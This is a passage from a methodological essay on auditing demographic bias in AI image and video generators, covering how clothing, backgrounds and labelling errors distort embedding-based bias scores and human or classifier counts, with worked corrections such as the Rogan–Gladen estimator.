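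The clothing explanation therefore requires that Sora's plain videos of men and women differ in some feature that doctors also have. Sun and colleagues name clothing, glasses and other visual artefacts as candidates, but they don't report what the people in those videos wore, and they did not remove or swap any garment to see whether the score changed. The feature could be a white coat that resembles women's pale tops. It could equally be lighting, age, expression or spectacles, since changing "man" to "male doctor" may alter all of these together. The matched comparison is good evidence that something other than gender distorted the first score, but weaker evidence that clothing did.

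### How far the matched result can be trusted

The rerun covered only three jobs, all stereotypically male, whose first scores had looked too low, and Sun and colleagues give a figure for just one of them. It is therefore unclear how matching affects scores that looked right the first time. It might also push the scores for nurses and librarians towards men, or change the results for airline pilots and security guards, who wear uniforms. If matching improves the measurement, it should bring scores closer to the raters' counts in every job, including jobs where that means a smaller bias. Running it on all 17 occupations would have tested this.

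The new d may also be larger because its denominator is smaller. Variety in the doctors' clothes widens the spread of their scores only if the comparison men and women dress differently. Matching removes that variation, so d can rise even if the mean does not change. This could fully explain the increase for engineers and software developers, because a spread three times as wide would cut a d of 1.3 to about 0.4. It is a less likely explanation for doctors, because getting from 1.3 to 0.04 in either direction would require a spread more than 30 times as wide, or about four times as wide with a generous allowance for sampling error. The raw means and standard deviations would be enough to tell, but the paper reports neither.

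For the same reason, a d above 0.8 doesn't show that the association is strong. If Sora generated 30 similar men in similar coats for the prompt "a doctor", their similarity would inflate the effect size. A generator that produced more varied doctors, but the same share of men, could score lower and look fairer.

Matching may even overstate the association with men. If Sora puts male doctors in white coats and female doctors in something darker, the doctor's score is 2 (bottom row of the table), and half of it comes from his coat. An auditor who uses this control should therefore look at the two comparison sets side by side before trusting the score.

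The matched test may add little to a count of men and women. If Sora nearly always draws a man for "a doctor", its videos for "a doctor" and "a male doctor" should look much the same. The test measures whether unlabelled doctors look more like labelled male doctors or labelled female ones, so it is close to being a gender classifier for doctors. Such a classifier is useful because an auditor can run it on thousands of videos without human raters, but here raters had already supplied the answer. People use embedding tests partly to find links that a count would miss, and matching makes the score more reliable by removing most of what those links could consist of.

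An auditor who wants a classifier could drop d and report the share of videos with positive scores. That share is easy to compare with a human count, and it doesn't grow just because the videos look alike.

Matching also does not guarantee that the embedding test will agree with human viewers. Wang and colleagues had matched their comparison images in this way. They showed students some of the neutral images and asked whether each seemed more closely linked with men or with women. The students chose men for 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images, a gap of 45 points. For career and family, the gap was 35 points. The embedding test instead found a larger effect for career and family than for science and arts, where the effect size was only 0.19. This is another case in which the test barely detected a difference that people saw, though the result may not be robust because only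 three students took part and they saw 20 images at a time.

### Race scores without a matched control

Sun and colleagues report no matched comparison for race, such as "a European American doctor" against "an African American doctor". Without that control, the five occupations they class as White-associated had an average d of 0.93 towards European Americans, and the five they class as Black-associated, including bus drivers and janitors, averaged 0.27 in the same direction.

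Doctors belong to the first group, so the videos that showed no link with men contributed to a large average link with European Americans. Both results can hold because clothes that distinguish the comparison men from the comparison women may not distinguish the European American videos from the African American ones. In that case, the clothes would not affect the race score.

But clothes could also have raised the race scores. If Sora dresses European Americans more formally when the prompt mentions no job, the test will rate anyone in a collar as slightly more European American. Brightness could also affect the scores, because a white coat makes a picture brighter. Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, traced many of the associations in the early layers of image encoders, including those for skin tone, to simple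 features such as pixel brightness. We don't know whether this affects CLIP's final embeddings of Sora's videos, and a matched race control would be the obvious way to find out.

The average of 0.27, a modest lean towards European Americans, might also just reflect who appeared in the videos, since white workers are the majority (55% to 63%) in all five Black-associated occupations in the US. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

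### The encoder's share of the result

Whether clothes cancel out gender depends on how much weight the encoder gives to each. In the toy example they count equally. Halving the clothing numbers, so that the plain men are (1, −0.5), the women (−1, 0.5) and the doctor (1, 0.5), raises the doctor's score from 0 to 1.2. Doubling them instead lowers it to −1.2. The same videos could therefore show an association of doctors with men, with women or with neither, depending on the encoder.

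Brinkmann and colleagues ran the image association tests on six encoders and found large disagreements. One test asked whether pictures of European Americans were closer to pleasant images than pictures of African Americans were. BEiT gave an effect size of 1.28 and ViT-MAE gave −0.81, although both were trained on the same collection of images. Even for the supposedly safe comparison of flowers and insects, effect sizes ranged from 1.68 to −1.15. The encoders agreed more on the direction of gender associations. All six linked men with careers and women with family, but the effect sizes ranged from negligible (0.14) to very large (1.41).

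CLIP has also learned associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that the biases of encoders that handle both images and text depend on their training data. A score from the video test therefore reflects both Sora's associations and CLIP's. Sun and colleagues used only CLIP, so nobody knows whether the doctors' −0.04 would hold with a different encoder. They have released their code and data, so others could check this without generating new videos.

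### Why the scores still tracked the workforce

Across the 17 occupations, the uncontrolled gender scores correlated at 0.93 with men's share of US workers in each job. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found a similar correlation for words, 0.90 across 50 occupations. The high correlation for images seems at first to conflict with the test's inability to detect that the doctors are men.

A correlation can miss a confound partly because it ignores the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 0.5 from every effect size, or halving them all, would leave the correlation at 0.93, so a confound that weakened the link with men equally in all occupations would not show up.

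The choice of jobs also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because many of them are far from gender-balanced. Women make up 78% to 96% of the workers in the five female-associated occupations, but only 5% of airline pilots and 15% of engineers. A test that only separated librarians and secretaries from pilots and engineers would already correlate well with these shares. The correlation for awards depends heavily on one data point, the Nobel Peace Prize. Across the Nobel prizes and the Turing Award, race scores correlated at 0.99 with the share of laureates who are not Black, but that share is 89% for the Peace Prize and between 97% and 100% for the other six awards.

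Doctors are also the male-associated occupation closest to an even split, with men making up 63% of the workforce. A score near zero therefore conflicts less with the workforce figures than with the videos, where more than 90% of the doctors were men. The correlation measures how closely the scores match the workforce. If Sora exaggerates the share of men among doctors, a test that measured the videos perfectly would give doctors a score close to that of pilots, and its correlation with the workforce might well be lower.

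Clothes may even have helped put the jobs in the right order. If nurses and housekeepers in Sora's videos dress more like the plain comparison women, and security guards more like the men, clothing alone would put many of the jobs in that order. The same confound would then hide the association for doctors and strengthen it for other jobs.

The 0.93 is therefore decent evidence that the test ranks occupations roughly as the labour market does, but not that any one score is right. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to rely on outside statistics because word embeddings contain no people to count. With videos, an auditor can compare the scores for each job with human counts from the same videos, and should do that first. This check also matters for the study's conclusions about debiasing prompts, which are based on the same uncontrolled scores.

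### The published version and later generators

The paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026. The published version keeps the finding about the raters, the range of 0 to 0.5 and the advice to control for gender and race in the comparison sets. It omits the appendix, which contains the −0.04 and the matched result above 0.8, so the preprint is the version to cite for those two numbers. Without them, readers can tell that the control helped but not by how much or for which job, and they cannot see that the stated range conflicts with the figure for doctors.

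Sun and colleagues suggest applying the test to Sora 2, which adds sound, and to open-source video generators. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on any of them.

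## Counting people: what raters and classifiers infer from clothing

Raters' counts showed that the embedding test failed on Sora's doctors, but clothing can also influence the label each doctor gets. Replacing the embeddings with counts therefore may not remove the confound. The problem is worst when labelling errors differ between jobs, because an auditor may then attribute the difference to the generator.

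### Business suits, janitors' uniforms and perceived race

In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) tested whether clothes change the race people see in a face. They made 16 faces by computer, each in 13 versions that ran in equal steps from White to Black. They put business clothes on half of the faces and a janitor's clothes on the other half, and swapped the outfits between participants so that neither outfit was always paired with the same faces. In the first experiment, 34 undergraduates pressed a key to label each face White or Black as quickly and accurately as they could. In the second, 22 undergraduates did the same task with a mouse, and the researchers excluded one who had not followed the instructions.

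In both experiments, the janitor's clothes made students more likely to label a face Black. The regression coefficients for clothing were 0.18 and 0.26, which means the janitor's clothes multiplied the odds of that label (its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) by about 1.20 and 1.30. If students label a face in business clothes Black 50% of the time, they would label it Black 54.5% or 56.5% of the time in the janitor's clothes. If they label a face in business clothes Black only 2% of the time, the janitor's clothes would raise that to no more than 2.6%.

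The face mattered far more than the clothes. Judging by the coefficients, changing the outfit had about as much effect as moving the face a sixth of a step along the continuum. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.01 to 1.42 and 1.05 to 1.60 for the two odds ratios.

Clothing had more influence when the face was racially ambiguous. This pattern was clear in the first experiment (p < 0.01) and borderline in the second (p = 0.05). The fitted effect of clothing was close to zero for faces at the two ends of the continuum.

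The clothes affected students' mouse movements even when they did not change the answer. Students started at the bottom of the screen and clicked "White" or "Black" in the top corners. When a student labelled a face in janitor's clothes White, or a face in business clothes Black, the mouse path bent further towards the other corner than when the answer fitted the clothes. The bend was larger for ambiguous faces. Response times were almost identical (1,169 and 1,171 milliseconds), so an auditor who recorded only answers and timings would have missed this effect.

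In an audit, this error would make a generator look more stereotyped than it is. If the generator drew the same ambiguous faces as executives and as janitors, raters would report more Black janitors than Black executives. The gap would probably be a few percentage points at most, and smaller if most of the faces were unambiguous. But these students were mostly white and had to choose quickly between two answers. Raters who have more time or can answer "cannot tell" might rely on clothes less.

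The odds ratios apply only to race and two outfits, so an auditor can't use them to correct gender labels or estimate the effect of a background. Hester and Hehman (2023) say in *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception* that little research has examined clothing as a cue to social categories. They attribute this partly to the number of possible outfits, since the same jeans can give a different impression depending on the wearer, the place and the rest of the outfit. They also argue that viewers combine dress with the face, body and setting. If so, an auditor needs to measure the effect of a surgical cap or hard hat in the images being audited.

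Raters also differ from one another. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed 24 photographs of faces to 88 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States, and students in different countries assigned different races to the same faces. The samples were small, but the result is a good reason for auditors to report where their raters live and to use raters from the same countries for every generator they compare.

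### What automated labellers get wrong

Most large audits use programs to label the images. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked seven such programs against human labels in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* They gave 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", to three generators (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0) and made 20 images per prompt with each, for a total of 6,000. Two people labelled every image and discussed their disagreements.

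They could not assign a gender in 12.48% of the images, because the image showed several people or nobody, or the face was blurred or hidden. A program that always returns a gender label will still count these images.

Lyu and colleagues scored each prompt by the difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their sum, and averaged the scores over all prompts. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 1 means that each prompt produced only one gender. The table shows how accurately each program labelled the clear images it kept, and the score it gave Dreamlike. Dreamlike's score based on the human labels was 0.631. Lyu and colleagues built the program in the last row.

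| Program | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Score for Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 0.662 |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 0.594 |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 0.596 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 0.628 |

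CLIP-Prob had the most accurate labels but the largest error in its bias score, an overestimate of 26.95%. It keeps only images for which CLIP is at least 90% confident, which meant discarding 80.9% of the clear images. Just over three clear images per prompt remained for each generator. Small samples inflate this kind of score because they are often uneven by chance. A generator that produced men and women with equal probability would score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, but 0.50 with three. The effect is strongest for prompts near an even split, which may be why CLIP-Prob overestimated the least biased generator most and ranked it as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3.

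All the programs recognised men more reliably than women, which makes male-dominated jobs look slightly more male than they are and female-dominated jobs look more balanced. If a generator draws 20 women for "a nurse", a program that recognises 77% of women will report about 15 women and 5 men. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. MiVOLO's overall scores were within 3% of the human ones for all three generators, but its scores for individual Dreamlike prompts were wrong by an average of 0.209 on a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). An auditor who reports results for particular jobs should therefore check the labels for those jobs.

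CLIP-Enhance, built by Lyu and colleagues, adds three steps before CLIP assigns a gender. It rejects images in which a face detector finds no clear face, then rejects those in which a second person takes up more than half as much area as the largest. Finally, it crops the image to the remaining person. CLIP-Enhance removed 82.91% of the unclear images, and its bias scores were within 1.23% of the human scores.

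Lyu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of clothing, because they neither varied the clothes nor compared error rates between outfits. The remedy removes much of the background and discards images without a visible face, but it keeps the clothes because the crop contains the whole person. If a generator often draws surgeons in masks and lawyers without them, the face filter will discard more surgeons than lawyers, and the share of women among the remaining surgeons may differ from the share among those discarded.

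Gender classifiers can still make more errors on women than on men when clothing is cropped out of the image. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 portraits with two versions of Stable Diffusion and cropped them to the face to exclude clothing and background. They counted a label as correct if it matched the gender named in the prompt. For plain prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, DeepFace labelled 100% of the men correctly, but only 76.5% of the women and 58.5% of the Black women. FairFace labelled 100% of the men and 99.8% of the women correctly in the same images.

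Expression and grooming also made a large difference. DeepFace recognised only 9.7% of the women whom Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew as "unhappy" as women. Some of these faces may have been ambiguous, but FairFace recognised at least 88.7% of the women for every negative trait, so DeepFace caused most of the errors. Doh and colleagues observed that the unhappy women looked older and less groomed, and wore no make-up. Hester and Hehman count make-up and hairstyle as dress, so by their definition cropping an image to the face removes only some of a person's dress.

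### How unequal errors create a gap between jobs

An auditor can calculate the effect of labelling errors from two rates. One is the share of women whom the labeller recognises as women, and the other is the share of men whom it mislabels as women:

observed share of women = true share × women recognised + (1 − true share) × men mislabelled

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − men mislabelled) / (women recognised − men mislabelled)

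As a hypothetical example, suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women as surgeons and as accountants, with all the surgeons in surgical caps and all the accountants in office clothes. The labeller correctly identifies 80% of the women in caps as women and 99% of those in office clothes, and mislabels 2% of the men in each group.

| | Surgeons in caps | Accountants in office clothes |
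|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 50% | 50% |
| Observed share | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 2% = 41% | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 2% = 50.5% |
| Corrected with separate rates | (41 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 50% | (50.5 − 2) / (99 − 2) = 50% |
| Corrected with one average rate | (41 − 2) / (89.5 − 2) = 44.6% | (50.5 − 2) / (89.5 − 2) = 55.4% |

The labeller is right about 94% of the time overall, but it still creates a false gap of 9.5 points. In the last row, a correction that uses one error rate for all clothes, based on the 89.5% average of 80% and 99%, widens the false gap to 10.9 points. The correction has to use a separate rate for each type of clothing.

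Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied the same correction to real image generators. People labelled about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, 64.2% of them as women. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and mislabelled 1.7% of men as women labelled 61.0% of the faces as women. The formula gives (61.0 − 1.7) / (94.7 − 1.7) = 63.8%, which reduces the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. Earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of between 0.32% and 2.35%, small enough that classifier errors like these could have affected them.

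Teo and colleagues also used CLIP to label images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo with the face of an individual". CLIP labelled 20.3% of the images as women. The correction lowered this to 18.7%, close to the 18.6% from human labels. Teo and colleagues report that the relative error fell from 9.14% to 0.05%, but the rounded shares imply about 0.5% after correction.

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* how to apply it separately to each group when error rates differ. They also warn that the rates must be valid for the population in the study, and meeting that requirement is the main difficulty for an auditor. Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy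 on real portraits and found that it carried over to generated ones, but an error rate measured on bare-headed portraits may not hold for people in surgical caps.

In Gupta and Brown's audit, DeepFace labelled 23.6% of 8,000 images as women, but the corrected share depends heavily on which error rates are used. With the rates that Doh and colleagues measured on plain faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it would be 30.8%. With their rates for version 2.1, where DeepFace recognised only 51.1% of women and mislabelled 0.4% of men, it would be 45.8%. The second figure is implausible because it would mean that DeepFace had mislabelled about 23% of the images, or 11 in every 50, whereas the reviewer who checked 50 of them disagreed with only two. The first figure implies between three and four errors in 50, which is compatible with the check, although the check does not confirm it. The auditor should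 measure error rates on images from the audit itself.

Correction also makes the result less certain. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 images of surgeons and estimates the error rates from 100 women and 100 men in caps. The 95% margin of error, calculated with the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues, is about 6.6 points around the corrected 50%, compared with 3.0 points around the uncorrected 41%. Checking 400 people of each gender would reduce it to about 4.7 points. Generating more images of surgeons without checking more labels could not reduce it below about 5.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimated error rates.

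Correcting for a labeller's error rates can produce an impossible result. If the labeller marks 1% of welders as women but is thought to mislabel 2% of men as women, the corrected share of women is negative. Sampling error could cause this when the true share is near zero. Otherwise, the auditor probably measured the error rates on the wrong kind of image.

### A procedure for labelling

Raters should not see the prompt. Someone who knows an image came from the prompt "a nurse" can guess the gender without looking closely, and the guess will follow the stereotype the audit is meant to measure. Showing images from different jobs in random order also helps, since a rater who sees 50 surgeons in a row will soon work out the prompt.

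One group of raters should see only the face, with the clothing and background cropped out or masked, and a second group can label the full images. Using different people for each version prevents raters from remembering their earlier answers. If the face-only group reports 48% women among surgeons and the other group reports 41%, something outside the crop moved the count by 7 points. The cause could be the cap, the hair or the operating theatre, so the auditor would need further tests to attribute the difference to clothing.

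Both groups need a "cannot tell" option, and the auditor should report how often they use it for each job. Among Lyu and colleagues' images, 24.0% showed women, 63.5% showed men and 12.5% were unclear. Women made up 27.4% of the clear images, but their share of all images could range from 24.0% if none of the unclear images showed women to 36.5% if all of them did. The true range is narrower because some of the unclear images showed nobody. Unclear images were more common in Stable Diffusion XL (18.3%) than in Stable Diffusion 3 (7.2%), so leaving them out affects the two generators differently.

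At least two people should label each image independently. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each label half the people as women, they will agree half the time by chance. If they agree on 90% of the images, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Lyu and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.86. Two raters who both assume that anyone in a surgical gown is a man will agree perfectly, so high agreement does not show that the labels are right. The auditor should calculate agreement separately for each type of clothing, since the average can be high even when agreement on masked surgeons is low.

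The last step is to estimate the error rates for each type of clothing and apply the correction. This requires a sample of images with trustworthy labels, which are hard to get for generated people. One option is to have several raters examine enlarged faces and keep only the labels on which they agree. That excludes the hardest cases, so it probably makes the labeller look more accurate than it is. Another is to request "a woman surgeon in a surgical cap" and treat the gender in the prompt as the correct label, as Doh and colleagues did with their portraits. But the generator may add make-up or longer hair when the prompt names a woman, which would make her easier to recognise than the women it draws for "a surgeon". An auditor who tries both methods and gets similar error rates can have more confidence in the correction.

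### Labelling frames or whole clips

A labeller may assign different labels to the same person in different frames of a video. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took 16 evenly spaced frames from each generated video. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, labelled the gender and ethnicity of the person in every frame. Each model's label for the video was the majority vote over its frames, and the researchers then combined the three models' labels. They also calculated a stability score, the percentage of frames that match the final label. If the final label is "man" and 12 of the 16 frames have that label, the score is 75%.

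Labelling each frame can show that a person's apparent gender changes during a clip, which a single label for the clip would hide. But the vote across frames gives a frame that shows the back of a hard hat as much weight as one that shows a face. Suppose a builder faces the camera in four frames and the models label her a woman. If they label her a man in the other 12 because of her hat and jacket, the vote labels her a man. Cai and colleagues' models had to label each person "man" or "woman", even when the face was hidden.

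A high stability score doesn't rule out this mistake, because clothes usually stay the same throughout a short clip and a model that relies on them can give the same wrong label in every frame. The 16 labels are also far from independent, so an auditor who counted them as 16 people would greatly overstate the sample size.

Someone who watches the whole clip can rely on the best view of the face and ignore the rest. Cai and colleagues compared their automated labels with the judgments of three annotators on 400 videos and found correlations of 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. They attribute many of the disagreements to faces that appeared for only a few frames in fast-moving clips, which the models detected but people sometimes missed or guessed at. Labelling individual frames has the advantage of catching these faces, but a majority vote can discard that information if the remaining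 frames receive a different label.

The human check was also easier than an audit would be. The annotators checked whether each video showed the gender or ethnicity requested in the prompt, so they knew what to look for. This may have raised their agreement with each other, and the check is weak evidence of how well people or models label gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

An auditor can combine a classifier with human raters. The classifier labels only frames with a clear face and records "cannot tell" for clips that have none. Raters who haven't seen the prompt then label a sample of whole clips. Where their labels differ from the classifier's, the auditor should check the frames to see whether the classifier relied on clothing or the raters missed the face. The final count should include each clip once.

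### What cropping loses

Cropping removes information that viewers legitimately use. Hester and Hehman point out that people choose their clothes, sometimes to express an identity, but have much less choice about their faces. A face-only label may therefore be less accurate than a full-image label for a real person who expresses gender mainly through dress. Generated people don't choose their clothes, but the generator may still use a skirt or a headscarf to depict a woman. If raters label her a man because the auditor cropped out that clothing, the error comes from the crop.

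A tight crop can also remove hair, and in a full-length image it may leave a face too small to judge. Both problems could lead to more "cannot tell" answers, probably for some jobs more than others, since a generator might show welders at full length and lawyers from the shoulders up. Framing would then distort the results instead of clothing.

If viewers take a masked surgeon for a man because of the gown, they see a male surgeon, however a rater would classify the face alone. The full-image count is therefore the better estimate of whom viewers think they see, while the face-only count is better for testing whether the generator produces different faces for different jobs. An auditor who publishes only one count should say what it measures.

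## Testing whether a bias score depends on objects, colour or background

A human count can reveal that a bias score is wrong, as it did for the doctors in Sora's videos, but not which part of the picture distorted the score. Two tests help identify that part. A prediction test checks whether a classifier can predict a person's gender from everything except the person. A sensitivity test changes one feature, such as the background, and recalculates the bias score. Researchers developed both tests on photographs, so an auditor has to adapt them to generated images.

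### Predicting gender from the rest of the picture

Meister, Zhao and colleagues devised the prediction test in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022). They hid different parts of the photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and trained a new classifier for each version to predict the perceived gender of the people shown.

The measure of success is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the classifier's threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image of a woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen image of a man. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose two women score 0.8 and 0.4, and two men score 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in three of the four possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Accuracy would be misleading here because 69.2% of the labelled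 COCO images show men. A classifier that always answered "man" would be right that often, but its AUC would be 50%.

| What the classifier could see | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the photograph | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
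| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| A white rectangle on black, in the person's place | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the photograph (three numbers) | 58.0% |

Covering the person with a rectangle hides the face, hair and clothes but leaves the scene visible. The classifiers linked athletic scenes with men and city backgrounds with women. The rectangle also shows the person's size and position in the picture. People labelled female filled 18% of the image on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male, so the size of a blank rectangle is itself a clue to the label. A mask that follows the body reveals more, because it keeps the outline of the person's hair and clothes.

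The labels may account for part of the result. Meister and colleagues took them from captions, counting a person as female if two of the five captions used a word such as "woman". If caption writers assumed that a distant snowboarder was a man, the snow would predict the label partly because it had influenced the caption. The signal was weaker in a second collection, OpenImages, where the AUC with the person covered was 63.1%. But a classifier trained on covered COCO photographs still reached 60.7% on OpenImages, so the pattern isn't limited to COCO.

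Meister and colleagues caution that AUC is not a measure of fairness and that these correlations are not necessarily harmful. A high AUC also doesn't show that a particular bias score depends on the background, because a classifier given only backgrounds has to use them, and a model given the whole picture may not. To test for that dependence, an auditor has to change the background and check whether the score changes.

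### Altering a feature and recalculating the score

Hirota and colleagues ran this test on four collections of photographs (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE), with between 4,724 and 28,785 usable images each. The models they tested interpret images rather than generate them.

They began with a prediction test, using equal numbers of men and women so that chance was 50%. These are the ranges of accuracy across the four collections:

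| What the classifier could see | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A list of detected objects | 70.6% to 81.3% |
| The background, with a box around the person blacked out | 58.3% to 66.3% |
| Colour (the image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels) | 56.3% to 68.0% |
| Lighting | 49.9% to 60.1% |

The object lists predicted gender better than the backgrounds did, although many of the objects must have been visible in the backgrounds. One possible reason is that some objects were on the person. COCO's object types include ties and handbags. Another possible reason is that a list is easier to learn from than pixels when there are only a few thousand images.

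Hirota and colleagues then measured bias in two ways. They asked six vision-language models 81 questions about each person's traits, skills and suitability for jobs, such as whether the person was selfish. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The score, YGap, is:

YGap = share of "Yes" answers for men − share of "Yes" answers for women

If a model answers "Yes" for 42% of men and 40% of women, YGap is 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

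Five variants of CLIP each retrieved the 1,000 images closest to neutral phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" from a gender-balanced set. The score, MaxSkew, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the more common gender's share to one half. If 600 of the 1,000 images show men, MaxSkew is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. An even split gives zero, and retrieving only one gender gives 0.69.

They altered each feature at three strengths. The weakest versions shifted the hue or brightness by up to 10 units on a 255-unit scale, blacked out 10% of the detected objects, or blurred the background with a radius of 10. The strongest used shifts of up to 30 units, 30% of the objects and a radius of 40. Feature sensitivity is then the relative change in the bias score:

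Δ = 100 × |original score − altered score| / |original score|

LLaVA-OneVision had a YGap of −1.13 percentage points on COCO-gender, which means it answered "Yes" slightly more often for women. After weak background blur, YGap was −3.01 points. Dividing the 1.88-point difference by 1.13 gives a Δ of 166%.

Among weak alterations, blurring the background changed bias scores the most, by up to 175% for the vision-language models and 43% for the CLIP variants. The largest changes at any strength were 203% and 51%. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed YGap by up to 49%. Blacking out objects could also change which model looked best. Qwen2-VL had the lowest bias on FACET of the models Hirota and colleagues ranked, but the second highest after they blacked out objects.

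Changes in lighting had little effect. They moved YGap by less than 10% in every case, and MaxSkew by less than 3% in three of the four collections. In the fourth, PHASE, strong lighting changes moved one CLIP variant's MaxSkew by 13%. PHASE was also the only collection in which lighting predicted gender much better than chance.

That fits the theory that altering a feature matters more when the feature is linked to gender, but the overall relationship was loose. The correlation between how well a feature predicted gender and how far it moved the score was 0.54 for CLIP variants and 0.31 for vision-language models. Predictive strength therefore accounts for about 29% and 10% of the variation in Δ, respectively (the squared correlations).

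### Small scores produce large percentages

The 175% result corresponds to a change of only 1.61 percentage points in "Yes" answers. Relative change depends heavily on how close the original score was to zero, as these results for weak background blur show:

| Model and collection | Original YGap (points) | YGap after blur | Change in points | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
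| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 104% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 29% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, MIAP | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.17 | about 850% |

Qwen2-VL's answers shifted more on PHASE than on FACET, yet its Δ on PHASE was less than a third as large. Hirota and colleagues left out the last row and every other case where the original YGap was below half a percentage point. This removes the most extreme figures, but a minor shift can still double a score of 0.65.

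The original score can also be small because positive and negative gaps cancel. A model that favours men by 10 points on half the questions and women by 10 points on the other half has an overall YGap of zero. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a method for reducing differences in how Stable Diffusion 2.0 depicts men and women. The method brought a signed summary score close to zero but reversed some of the gaps. Afterwards, the absolute sizes of the gaps tied to occupations added up to 129% of their original total.

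For CLIP, the 43% figure also depends on the order of calculation. The published average MaxSkew rises from 0.180 to 0.250, an increase of 38%, so Hirota and colleagues probably calculated the changes separately before averaging them. Either way, the number of images showing the more common gender rises from roughly 60 to 64 in every 100 retrieved, which is easier to interpret than a percentage of a logarithm.

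### The probability argument

Hirota and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting a large Δ when a feature is linked to gender. With the background as the feature, a model's answers for one gender depend on two things:

p(answer | gender) = sum over backgrounds of p(answer | gender, background) × p

The first term on the right is the model's output for a person of that gender in a given background, and the second is how often people of that gender appear in that background.

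If men and women appear in the same mix of backgrounds, the second term is the same for both. Hirota and colleagues then assume that the alteration does not depend on gender and leaves the overall mix unchanged, so the answers should stay about the same and Δ should be small. If men and women appear in different backgrounds, the alteration disturbs the link between gender and background, so the answers change and Δ is large.

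The assumption about the mix doesn't hold for blurring, because few of the original photographs had heavily blurred backgrounds. Suppose men and women appear in exactly the same places, and a model answers "Yes" for 60% of men and 40% of women. If the unfamiliar blur lowers the figure for men to 50% and doesn't change the figure for women, the gap falls from 20 points to 10, so Δ is 50% even though background and gender were unrelated.

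A small Δ can be equally misleading. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women are in offices, and the rest are in parks. A model answers "Yes" for 60% of people in offices and 20% of people in parks, regardless of gender. It therefore answers "Yes" for 52% of men and 28% of women, and the 24-point gap is due entirely to the setting, as in the earlier example with suits. If the model can still recognise a blurred office but answers "Yes" 10 points less often in both settings, the rates fall to 42% for men and 18% for women. The gap is still 24 points, so Δ is zero.

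A large Δ therefore shows that the score isn't robust to that alteration, but it doesn't prove that background and gender were linked. A small Δ shows only that this alteration made little difference. The lighting results support the theory, but they may also reflect how mild the changes were. There is no basis for treating a 30-unit change in brightness as equivalent to blacking out 30% of the objects.

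### Deciding which score is right

Blurring the background and blacking out objects both remove context, but they moved the scores in opposite directions. Across five CLIP variants and four collections, weak blurring raised the average MaxSkew in all 20 cases, and blacking out 10% of the objects lowered it in all 20. If the altered score were the true one, the original would be too low according to the blurring test and too high according to the object test.

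Both results have several plausible explanations. Blur may make the person stand out and so increase the effect of gender. Black patches may hide objects linked to gender, or they may make the images harder to rank. A random ranking would retrieve roughly equal numbers of men and women, so noise in the ranking tends to lower MaxSkew.

Unfamiliar images are a bigger problem here than in the prediction test. Meister and colleagues trained each classifier on masked photographs, and the colour of the rectangles made almost no difference (70.8% with black, 70.7% with white). But Hirota and colleagues gave altered photographs to models that had not been trained on such patches.

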